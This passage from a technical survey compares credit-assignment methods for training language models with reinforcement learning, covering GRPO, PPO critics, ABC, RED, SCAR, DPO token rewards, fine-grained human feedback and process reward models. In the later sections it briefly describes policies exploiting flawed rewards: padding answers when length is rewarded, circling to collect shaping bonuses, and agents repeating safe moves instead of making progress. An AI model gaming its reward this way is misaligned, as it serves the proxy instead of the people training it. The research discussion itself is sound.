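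*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) reports that a standard critic had negative explained variance, meaning that its predictions were less accurate than a constant guess. Training with it never reached GRPO's best accuracy of 56.4%, whereas a redesigned critic, combined with a new rule for passing credit back through the response, reached 61.4%. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) defends critics by arguing that an inaccurate baseline does less harm than inaccurate rewards for individual steps, because a baseline leaves the training goal unchanged. This holds for $\lambda = 1$, but with a smaller $\lambda$ the critic's errors bias the gradient.

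### Finding the bad sentence by averaging

Without a critic, training can still single out the false sentence by comparing many rollouts. In a simplified model, a response has four sentences, each sentence independently has a 50% chance of being correct, and the reward is the fraction that are correct. Rollouts with a correct sentence about air pressure then average 0.625, and those with a false one average 0.375. The overall average is 0.5, so the correct word, "falls", gets an average advantage of +0.125, and the incorrect "rises" gets −0.125. For a phrase that doesn't affect the score, the upward and downward updates roughly cancel.

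The cost depends on how much the other sentences vary. Getting one sentence right raises the reward by $1/n$. Each of the other $n - 1$ sentences adds either 0 or $1/n$, with a standard deviation of $1/(2n)$. Independent variances add, so together the others have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n-1}/(2n)$. The effect of one sentence relative to this noise is

$$\frac{1/n}{\sqrt{n-1}/(2n)} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

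This is 1.15 for four sentences and 0.20 for a hundred.

Now compare the average reward of rollouts that got the sentence right with the average of those that got it wrong. With $N$ rollouts, about half in each set, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{n-1}/(n\sqrt{N})$. For the effect to be twice its standard error,

$$N = 4(n-1)$$

A response of four sentences needs 12 rollouts, and one of a hundred needs 396. The rollouts also get longer. At 20 tokens per sentence, the policy has to generate 960 tokens for the shorter response and 792,000 for the longer one, so the number of generated tokens grows roughly with the square of the response's length.

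Learning from scalar rewards is in some ways easier than this estimate implies, because the same rollouts provide evidence about all $n$ sentences at once, and the policy can carry over what it learns about air pressure from other prompts. But the estimate also leaves out some difficulties. Real rollouts do not line up sentence by sentence, and one early mistake often causes several later ones, which makes the mistakes harder to separate.

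A more general proof supports the estimate. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a final reward between 0 and 1, noise in the gradient estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of actions, unless the gradient itself shrinks. They measure noise as the estimate's variance relative to the square of its average size. The number of rollouts an update needs grows with this noise. In two simulated control tasks, lengthening episodes 40-fold, from 5 actions to 200, raised GRPO's noise about 28-fold in one task and 41-fold in the other.

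### When every rollout gets the same score

So far a partly correct answer has earned partial credit. Many checks for mathematics and code pass a response only if everything in it is right. With four sentences that are each right half the time, a rollout then succeeds with probability $1/16$, and a group of eight contains no success with probability

$$(15/16)^8 \approx 0.60$$

In those groups every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. About 60% of groups therefore provide no learning signal for GRPO, even though nearly half of the sentences in the failed rollouts were correct. If the reward were the fraction of correct sentences, all eight scores would be equal in only about 0.04% of groups.

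Adding sentences makes this much worse. With ten sentences, one rollout in 1,024 succeeds on average, and 99% of groups of eight contain no success. For an even chance of at least one success, a group must have 11 rollouts with four sentences and about 710 with ten. The number roughly doubles with each added sentence, whereas under partial credit it grew only in proportion to length.

When one rollout of eight succeeds, its advantage is +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, giving about +2.65 and −0.38. Lambert notes that researchers disagree about this step. Dividing gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all rollouts score the same, which distorts the average over prompts, but a rare success on a hard problem may be the most useful example for the policy to learn from.

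Groups in which every rollout succeeds also have zero advantages. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls both cases zero-variance prompts. Mishra and colleagues see this as a benefit because training automatically concentrates on problems at the edge of the policy's ability. But the policy still has to generate the wasted rollouts, and problems just beyond its ability contribute nothing. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares training checkpoints and finds a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance. Weaker models fail more problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the performance gap comes from the missing signal. One remedy is to move rollouts from easy questions to hard ones. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026)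 shows that a fixed eight rollouts per question can be too few for one question and more than enough for another.

PPO can learn from a group of rollouts that all failed if its critic is accurate. Suppose the critic was trained on enough successes elsewhere to predict a $1/16$ chance of success at the start of a four-sentence answer. The prediction rises to $1/8$ after a correct first sentence, then falls to 0 after a false second sentence. The drop shows that the second sentence was the mistake.

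### Long reasoning and agent tasks

A four-sentence answer is very short by current standards. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and gives typical sizes for the tasks in this research. In agent tasks, a model works in turns, each consisting of a message or tool call and the environment's reply.

| Task | Turns | Tokens | Decision points |
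|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 | 3–10 steps |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more | 20–100 steps |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 | 10–30 turns |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more | 20–100 or more turns |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 | 50–100 or more turns |

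If an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of correct ones afterwards, GRPO penalizes all the calls equally. Zhang reports that in one study, this kind of training led agents to repeat safe behavior instead of making progress, a failure known as the "echo trap".

It is harder to say how much worse credit assignment gets. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn task, but later says that no universal multiplier exists. In the simplified model above, a response 100 times as long needs about 100 times as many rollouts, but the ratio worsens only about tenfold. Token counts also exaggerate the problem. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success, and steps that don't affect the outcome add little noise to it. Zhang counts similar numbers of decision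 points in competition mathematics and software repair, despite a large difference in tokens.

Much of the extra difficulty of agent tasks comes from acting in an outside environment rather than from length. A step in a proof can be checked as soon as the model writes it, but the value of a web search depends on what comes back. A bad result may reflect a bad decision, missing information or a sensible experiment that failed. Trying a different action from the same point would help to tell these apart, but a website may have changed by then.

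Zhang proves that the text of past runs may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. For example, suppose an operator looks after servers and can see a warning light that the text log leaves out. The light is on half the time. The operator restarts the server when it is on and waits when it is off, and the problem always goes away. Two different worlds would produce this log:

- Restarting always works, but waiting fails when the light is on. On average, restarting is better by one half.
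- Waiting always works, but restarting fails when the light is off. On average, restarting is worse by one half.

In both worlds, the text before each decision is the same, every outcome is a success, and the two actions are equally common. No method that uses only the text, the actions and the outcomes can tell the worlds apart, however many runs are available. The missing evidence is what would have happened if the operator had taken the other action.

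Zhang also describes an unbiased way to estimate an action's effect when researchers can restore the exact state before it. They try both options from that state, let the rest of each run proceed under the same rules, and average the difference in reward. Feeding the earlier text back into the model is a weaker substitute because it doesn't restore the server's state.

The result doesn't rule out ordinary reinforcement learning. When a policy samples its actions at random based only on the visible text, the hidden light can't influence the choice, so comparing enough rollouts shows which action works better on average. The problem arises when logged decisions were made by someone who had information missing from the log. The same problem limits rich feedback, since a person who reads only the transcript of a single run may be unable to tell whether the restart was a mistake.

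### Why outcome rewards still work

Training on a single outcome score has still produced some of the largest gains in language models. DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, learned long chains of reasoning through GRPO with rewards for correct final answers. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Even the plain policy gradient with a simple baseline does unexpectedly well on language models, according to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), so the success doesn't depend on GRPO specifically.

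Averaging helps explain this, because more rollouts make up for crude credit and developers can buy more rollouts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for one model, with batches of about 3 billion tokens and large gains in capability. The developers also used more computation for grading to get finer signals, so the run doesn't show what outcome scores achieve alone. A pretrained model also gets most of its sentences right from the start, so training has fewer uncertain choices to sort out than the simplified model assumes.

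Wei and colleagues provide the most direct test of how much it helps to assign credit more finely. They compared GRPO with PPO at different batch sizes (rollouts per update) in more than 1,200 training runs. They also gave PPO's critics information hidden from the policy, such as reference solutions. In mathematics, the best version of PPO scored 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points higher than GRPO with 4 or 16 rollouts per update, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or more. For agents that work in a computer terminal, PPO scored up to 5.9 points higher with 128 and 512 rollouts, and the methods tied at 2,048. These agent results come from one training run per setting.

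Whether PPO or GRPO is the better choice therefore depends on how much computation a rollout takes. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours against 342). At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. Generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, and each rollout would take more computation on longer tasks.

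With human feedback, extra rollouts also can't correct a reward model that rewards the wrong features, such as length. They only make the policy learn those features more reliably.

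## Estimating each part's credit from a single score

A reward model processes every token of a response to score it, so its computation contains clues about which parts raised or lowered the score. Several methods use these clues to give each part its own reward. They need no further human feedback, and most use the reward model unchanged.

### Three ways to divide one score

The first two sentences of the boiling answer make a true claim, that water boils sooner, and give a false reason, that air pressure rises. A reward model might score the two together at 0.2, the first alone at 0.6, the second alone at −0.2 and an empty answer at 0. The false reason would then lower the score by 0.4 when it follows the claim it is meant to explain, but by only 0.2 on its own.

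*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced Attention Based Credit (ABC), which divides the score among tokens using the reward model's attention weights. These weights determine how much each token contributes when the model computes the score at the end of the response. ABC averages them over the last layer, rescales them to add up to 1, and gives each token that share of the score. If the score is +0.2, with 30% of the attention on sentence 1 and 70% on sentence 2, their rewards are +0.06 and +0.14. Sentence 2, which is false, gets the larger reward even if it drew attention because it was wrong. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that every token's reward has the same sign as the total.

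RED, the method behind the Mickey Mouse example, scores the response after every token and rewards each token with the change:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

Sentence 1 gets +0.6 and sentence 2 gets $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$. Zhang describes RED as training a small probe on the reward model's internal states, but Li and colleagues apply the model's existing scoring layer at every position.

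Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It adds the sentences one at a time, records how much each changes the score, and averages over every possible order. For $n$ sentences, where $v(S)$ is the score of a subset $S$, sentence $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

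With two sentences there are two orders, each with weight ½:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.6 - 0) + \tfrac12(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(-0.2 - 0) + \tfrac12(0.2 - 0.6) = -0.3$$

| Method | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole score at the end | 0 | +0.2 |
| ABC | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| RED | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| SCAR | +0.5 | −0.3 |

Every row adds up to 0.2. RED assigns the false sentence the full drop in score it caused, while the Shapley value splits the extra drop from combining the sentences equally between them.

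SCAR has to score incomplete answers, so it replaces the missing parts with blank spaces. Reward models learn from complete answers, so their scores for such text may mean little. The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the parts, or 16 scores for four sentences but about a million for twenty. Cao and colleagues therefore use an approximation whose computation grows with the square of the number of parts, and usually divide the text into phrases or sentences instead of tokens.

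### When the best policy stays the same

Extra rewards can teach a policy the wrong thing. If an agent earns a bonus whenever it moves towards a goal, it may learn to walk in circles and collect the bonus repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add to each step the reward

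$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and is usually 1 for text. This is *potential-based reward shaping*. They proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged and that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added transition reward guarantees this. With $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses over a response add up to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cannot favour one response over another. The first could, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential must therefore be zero at the end.

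RED meets this condition. Its potential is the reward model's score for the text so far, set to zero once the response ends. From any token onwards, the RED rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the text before that token. That earlier score acts as a baseline, so the average gradient stays the same. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as starting with better value estimates. A good potential can therefore speed up learning without changing the goal.

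ABC and SCAR don't fit the theorem as neatly. Chan and colleagues define ABC's potential as the final score times the attention on the tokens so far. Both quantities come from the finished response, and the same opening can lead to many endings, so the potential is not a function of the current state. Cao and colleagues instead prove that SCAR's rewards add up to the original score for every response. ABC's rewards do too when they replace the final reward. In both cases every policy earns the same average total as before, so the best policy doesn't change.

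PPO may not find that policy even when the totals are equal. It credits a token only with rewards that arrive at or after it, but under ABC and SCAR a later sentence can change the reward of an earlier one. Suppose the policy has written a sentence that scores 0.6 alone, and can either stop or repeat it in other words. The repetition would also score 0.6 alone, but the two together score 0.5, so the Shapley value gives each 0.25. From that point on, repeating earns 0.25 and stopping earns nothing, although stopping gives the higher total. The loss appears only in the reward of the first sentence, which PPO does not count against the repetition. RED would correctly give the repetition −0.1. Cao and colleagues left a fifth of the score at the end in two of their three tasks, but if that were done in this example, repeating would still earn more from that point on.

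Requiring the parts' rewards to add up to the original score is still a useful minimum. *RREDCoT* (2026), which redistributes rewards over long reasoning, points out that several variants of GRPO reweight tokens without preserving the total, and so change which policy is best.

### How much the division helps

Chan et al. and Cao et al. both trained policies with PPO on positive film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and helpful dialogue. As a control, they spread the score evenly over all tokens, which makes the reward dense without showing where a response succeeded.

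| Task and policy | Score at the end | Spread evenly | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC: reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| ABC: summaries, GPT-J 6B | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| ABC: dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| SCAR: reviews, GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| SCAR: summaries, Pythia 1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| SCAR: dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The ABC rows give average reward during training and the SCAR rows give reward on test prompts, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. In ABC's dialogue test, spreading the reward evenly over the response achieved most of the gain, which suggests that having rewards throughout it mattered more than how they were distributed. But spreading the reward evenly hurt in SCAR's dialogue test, which used the same family of policies and the same source of preferences. The benefit of dense reward apparently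 depends a good deal on the training setup.

Language models acting as judges also preferred the new policies to those trained with the score at the end. ABC won 69% of dialogue comparisons, and SCAR won 56% in dialogue and 61% in summarization. SCAR needs more compute when it divides the text more finely. In summarization, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours when the parts were tokens and 7 when they were phrases, with similar reward.

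Li and colleagues tested RED on question answering with three larger policies. They also had GPT-4 compare each trained policy with the model before reinforcement learning. The last two columns of the table give the trained policy's wins minus its losses, in percentage points.

| Policy | PPO reward | ABC reward | RED reward | PPO margin | RED margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
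| Llama 3 8B | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.16 | not tested | 4.50 | +6.5 | +5.0 |

RED raised the reward every time, but GPT-4's evaluations showed a clear improvement only with the oldest policy. ABC did worse than plain PPO, which Li and colleagues attribute to attention weights that don't reflect what determines the score. RED still beat a single reward at the end when they added random noise to its token rewards while preserving the total. The exact division of reward among tokens may therefore matter less than these methods imply.

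The most recent comparison is much less favourable to RED. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base with several methods under the same settings. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with reference answers, the win rate was 37.4% for GRPO and 13.2% for RED. Li and colleagues had also found smaller gains from RED with a method that, like GRPO, has no critic. RED may be less useful as a baseline with such methods, but that would not explain so large a loss.

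Hu and colleagues' own method, DATC, achieved 49.6%. It predicts whether GRPO's change to each token's probability would raise the reward. The prediction combines the policy's probabilities with the reward model's gradient, which estimates how the score would change if a token changed slightly. DATC then multiplies the shared advantage by a separate weight for each token. The weights average 1 across the response and never exceed 4. If "rises" in the boiling answer got the maximum weight, its advantage would go from −0.2 to −0.8, and the other tokens would get less of the penalty.

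When Hu and colleagues shuffled the same weights among the tokens of each response, the win rate fell to 32.6%, below GRPO, so the location of the weights mattered here. But DATC's guarantee covers only a small step in a simplified model, and DATC beat GRPO by much less on Qwen3-14B-Instruct (73.7% against 72.8%). Another gradient method, *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), adds its token estimates to the original coarser reward to limit the damage from wrong estimates. It scored 36.4% in Hu and colleagues' comparison, about the same as GRPO.

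### Learning rewards for segments

A reward model can also learn to score parts from the start, even if people have only compared whole responses. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, first divide each response into short segments. A new segment starts wherever a language model is very unsure of the next token, since the words inside a phrase are usually easier to predict than its beginning. The reward model scores each segment, and the average of these scores has to predict which response people preferred:

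$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T_A}\sum_{t} r_t^A - \frac{1}{T_B}\sum_{t} r_t^B\right)$$

where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the numbers of segments. If responses with a certain kind of phrase keep winning, training can raise the score of such phrases.

PPO then maximizes the sum of the segment rewards, although the reward model was fitted on their average. A response with two segments worth 1.0 each has a higher average than one with four segments worth 0.8 each, but a lower sum (2.0 against 3.2). The best policy under PPO can therefore differ from the one that whole-response scores would favour. Yin and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the typical reward at each position in a response. Without any such adjustment, their main policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 31.1% to 19.6%.

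They trained a separate reward model for each way of dividing the text and compared the resulting policies by the same measure:

| Unit of reward | Phi3-mini Instruct (3.8B) | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 18.9% | 16.3% |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 21.2% |
| Sentence | 25.6% | not tested |
| Segment | 31.1% | 25.1% |
| Token | 27.8% | 23.8% |

Scoring smaller units of text did not always improve results. A token can be a fragment of a word, and its contribution may depend on text that comes after it. When Yin and colleagues used an ordinary whole-response reward model to score segments, the Phi3-mini win rate fell to 14.4%, worse than before training, and the answers shrank to less than half their original length. One likely cause is that reward models tend to give unfinished answers low scores, so each extra segment may have added a penalty.

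### The token rewards inside DPO

Although DPO uses no reward model, the policy it trains implies a reward for every token:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before DPO, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from it. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and DPO raises the probability of "falls" from 70% to 85% and lowers the probability of "rises" from 20% to 5%. The token rewards are then $0.1 \ln(0.85/0.70) = +0.02$ for "falls" and $0.1 \ln(0.05/0.20) = -0.14$ for "rises".

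Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, prove that for an optimal policy these numbers equal a true token reward plus a potential difference:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of the text so far under the best policy. This is potential-based shaping again, so many different token rewards lead to the same policy and the same preferences. We cannot tell from DPO's numbers which of these rewards people had in mind. The numbers can still be useful as credit, because they measure how much each token changed the expected result.

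That interpretation holds only when the policy is close to optimal. For a given pair, DPO's loss puts equal weight on lowering the log-probability of each token in the rejected response, so, like GRPO, it can single out "rises" only over many examples.

There is little evidence that token rewards learned from feedback on a whole response show which tokens deserve credit. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries, then changed a summary of a job offer so that the salary was $250,000 instead of $38,000 and the job was a management position. The token rewards identified both errors, but the researchers call this a qualitative observation. In a similar example, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) found that token rewards were nearly uniform, catching some wrong tokens but missing subtler differences. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked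 the rewards during training and found that the fifth of tokens with the largest values only partly overlapped with the top fifth at the end. Some methods still rely on these rewards. For example, Reinforced Token Optimization uses them in PPO, according to *ARCA* (2026).

### Reasons that nobody recorded

Suppose two raters reject the boiling answer in favour of the same alternative, one because of the mistake about air pressure and the other because of the remark about pasta. Their labels are identical, so each of ABC, RED, SCAR and DPO would derive the same token rewards from either label.

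The penalty may still fall on "rises" if the reward model knows some physics, but the second rater's objection would have no effect. If each rater had marked the sentence they objected to, the marks would have identified different parts of the answer. Attention is an even weaker guide to anyone's reasons. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a film review describes scenes as "initially disturbing to sit through" but ends by praising the story. ABC gave much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to the important words earlier in the sentence.

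Better credit assignment can make a flawed reward model more harmful. If the model rewards length, an accurate Shapley value will assign positive credit to padding, and the policy will learn more quickly to pad its answers. Chan and colleagues warn that ABC could worsen this kind of over-optimization, though they didn't observe it in their experiments.

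## Human labels on spans and reasoning steps

Someone who rejects an answer usually knows which sentence they objected to, so the simplest way to get richer feedback is to have them mark it. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test of training on such marks in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, gives rewards during the response as well as at the end, and uses a separate reward model for each kind of error.

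### Three kinds of error

The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions using a few Wikipedia passages. Paid workers read one answer per question, marked the errors and sorted them into categories. The researchers then chose how long a stretch of text each category's reward should cover.

| Error category | Piece that gets a reward | Agreement between two workers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
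| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Sub-sentence, ending at a comma or semicolon | 83% | +1 or −1 |
| Wrong or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% | +1 or −1 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | Any number |

These sizes reflect how precisely people agree. When two workers marked the same 300 answers, they seldom chose exactly the same span, but they usually agreed on whether a sentence contained a false claim. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete, and two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$). The 15 workers had also passed a qualification test that most candidates failed, so a less selective project should expect lower agreement.

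The first two reward models are classifiers that take the answer as input and label each piece as faulty or not. The third is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of whole answers. To make its training pairs, the researchers used workers' rewrites of each answer, which fixed its errors. A rule ranked new answers by how well the passage sentences supporting them matched those supporting the rewrite.

### The reward for each token

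PPO needs a reward at every token, and Wu and colleagues combine the three models as follows:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k\, R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

$R_k(x, y, j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ assigns to piece $j$, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of that piece. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 everywhere else. The last term penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_{\text{init}}$. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. Choosing these weights is a separate problem.

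Suppose the reward models spot the false sentence in the boiling answer, find the remark about pasta irrelevant, and give the answer 1 for completeness. Sentences 1, 3 and 4 each contain a comma, so they have two sub-sentences. Leaving out the drift penalty, the rewards are:

| Sentence | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.5 | | +1.1 |
| 2 (false) | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
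| 3 | +0.6 | +0.5 | | +1.1 |
| 4 (pasta) | −0.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

Sentence 2 would have earned +0.8 with "falls" instead of "rises", so the mistake lowers the reward by 1.0. This reduction arrives at the end of the sentence, and PPO passes it back to earlier tokens. If $\lambda = 0.95$, the value Wu and colleagues used, and the critic predicts nothing useful, "rises" would receive 86% of the reduction, because only three tokens follow it in the sentence. The last token of sentence 1, 20 tokens before the end of sentence 2, would receive 36%. Sentences 3 and 4 would receive none.

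One weakness of the formula is that it adds up rewards, so a false sentence made of two relevant sub-sentences earns $0.3 + 0.3 - 0.5 = +0.1$, which is more than the policy would get for leaving it out. Every true and relevant sentence adds at least 0.8, which favours long answers. The relevance model partly limits this effect. When Wu and colleagues removed it, answers became 76% longer and copied large parts of the passages.

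### What the two experiments show

The cleaner of their two experiments used a classifier's scores instead of marked spans. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to produce toxic text, and Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on millions of human ratings, scored the results from 0 to 1. One policy received a reward of 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text, while the other received, after each sentence, the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. As in RED, these sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward minus a constant, so the two policies had the same goal as well as the same scorer.

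Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations per prompt and averaged the toxicity of the most toxic one across prompts. This average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with the whole-text reward and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. They had tuned the two runs separately, and the whole-text run ended up with a drift penalty three times as strong, which tends to keep toxicity high. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because a weaker penalty normally makes text less fluent, yet the policy trained with sentence rewards was more fluent. The experiment is good evidence for dense reward, at least in texts of up to 48 tokens, but it provides little evidence about human labels.

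The question-answering experiment used human labels. For comparison, the same workers also chose between pairs of answers, and a second policy was trained on those preferences in the standard way. Workers then compared the two policies on 200 test questions.

| Judgment | Fine-grained better | Tie | Preference-trained better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| Overall quality | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

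The policy trained on fine-grained feedback also made fewer factual errors and included less irrelevant material. But it was trained directly on these categories, while the other policy was trained on overall preference, so overall quality is the harder test. On overall quality, the fine-grained policy led 61 answers to 49. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in more than a quarter of such tests. On completeness, it led 39 to 19, and a gap at least that large would appear in about 1% of tests.

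The cause of the gains is also unclear, because the experiment changed the density of the feedback and its division into categories at the same time. Wu and colleagues could have separated the two effects by scoring the three categories once per answer, or by marking sentences only as good or bad, but they ran neither version. The policy, T5-large, has under a billion parameters. A larger reward model might infer from preferences alone much of what these workers had to point out.

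Wu and colleagues also report that their completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, while the preference model ranked only 57.2% correctly, not far above chance. They conclude that overall quality is more ambiguous to judge. That may be true, but the completeness model was predicting the output of a perfectly consistent matching rule, while the preference model was predicting human choices, which are less consistent. The relevance model agreed with human labels on 69.6% of sub-sentences, so about three in ten of its rewards had the wrong sign.

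### What the labels cost

Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question and cost about $1.65. In that time, a worker either compared four answers, which gives six pairwise comparisons, or marked and corrected a single answer. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, a later study with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, measured the extra time directly. Annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds to choose and also mark spans in both and give reasons. Reading the answers takes most of the time, so marking them adds only 9%. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 faults and 0.5 strengths per answer.

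Annotators agreed moderately on the overall choice but hardly at all on the exact spans. The researchers argue that this isn't real disagreement, because annotators weren't asked to mark everything and might well endorse each other's marks. That is plausible, but they didn't check it. Incomplete marking is also a problem for any reward model that treats unmarked text as good, since much of that text may contain faults the annotator passed over. The researchers avoid this problem by having the model rewrite the marked spans and then training on the rewrites. The resulting policy beat one trained on the ordinary choices, which supports collecting spans but doesn't show that they make good rewards.

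### Labels on reasoning steps

Such labels are easier to collect in mathematics, because a solution divides into steps and each step is usually right or wrong. A *process reward model* scores every step, while an *outcome reward model* scores only the finished solution. The best-known study of the difference is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems.

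People labeled each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered steps that were technically valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. For most of the project, they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mainly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because the model must have misrated at least one step in each. They estimate from a simulation that this selection method makes each label about 2.6 times as useful.

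Stopping at the first error reduces the labeling work and makes the extra information easy to identify. Step labels and an outcome check give the same information about a correct solution. If a 16-step solution is incorrect, the outcome check shows only that something is wrong, while the position of the first error adds up to $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits.

The process reward model learns to predict the label after each step. To compare solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the predicted probabilities, which gives the chance that every step is correct:

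$$S(x, y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

If the four sentences of the boiling answer were steps with probabilities 0.95, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95, the score would be their product, 0.08. One bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score, which suits proofs better than chatty explanations. The product also slightly favours short solutions, since twenty steps at 0.98 each score 0.67 and five score 0.90. Taking the lowest step score instead made little difference (77.6% of problems solved, against 78.2% with the product).

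### The best-of-500 comparison

Lightman and colleagues tested reward models by having them choose among many solutions to the same problem. Their large process model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems, choosing among 1,860 attempts at each. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts per problem, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. But the two large models were trained on different solutions, so these results don't isolate the effect of the labels.

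A smaller experiment does. The researchers trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of supervision:

- a label for each step, up to the first error
- a single label for whether every step was correct
- a check of the final answer

Human labels for all of this would have been too expensive, so the large process model supplied the labels instead. Each small model then chose the best of 500 solutions per problem. The models trained on step labels did clearly better at every training set size. Those trained on a single label covering all the steps came second, ahead of those trained on the final-answer check, which rewards solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

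The gap between the first two kinds of supervision is the best evidence here that locating the error helps in itself, because both came from the same judge and differed only in whether they showed where the error was. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap to easier credit assignment. An earlier study of school mathematics by Uesato and colleagues found similar final results from process and outcome supervision, but Lightman and colleagues suggest that it used too few step labels to show a difference. Whether the advantage should exist in principle is a separate, statistical question.

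All of this concerns choosing between solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged, so their results don't show that training a policy on step scores works.

### Step labels without people

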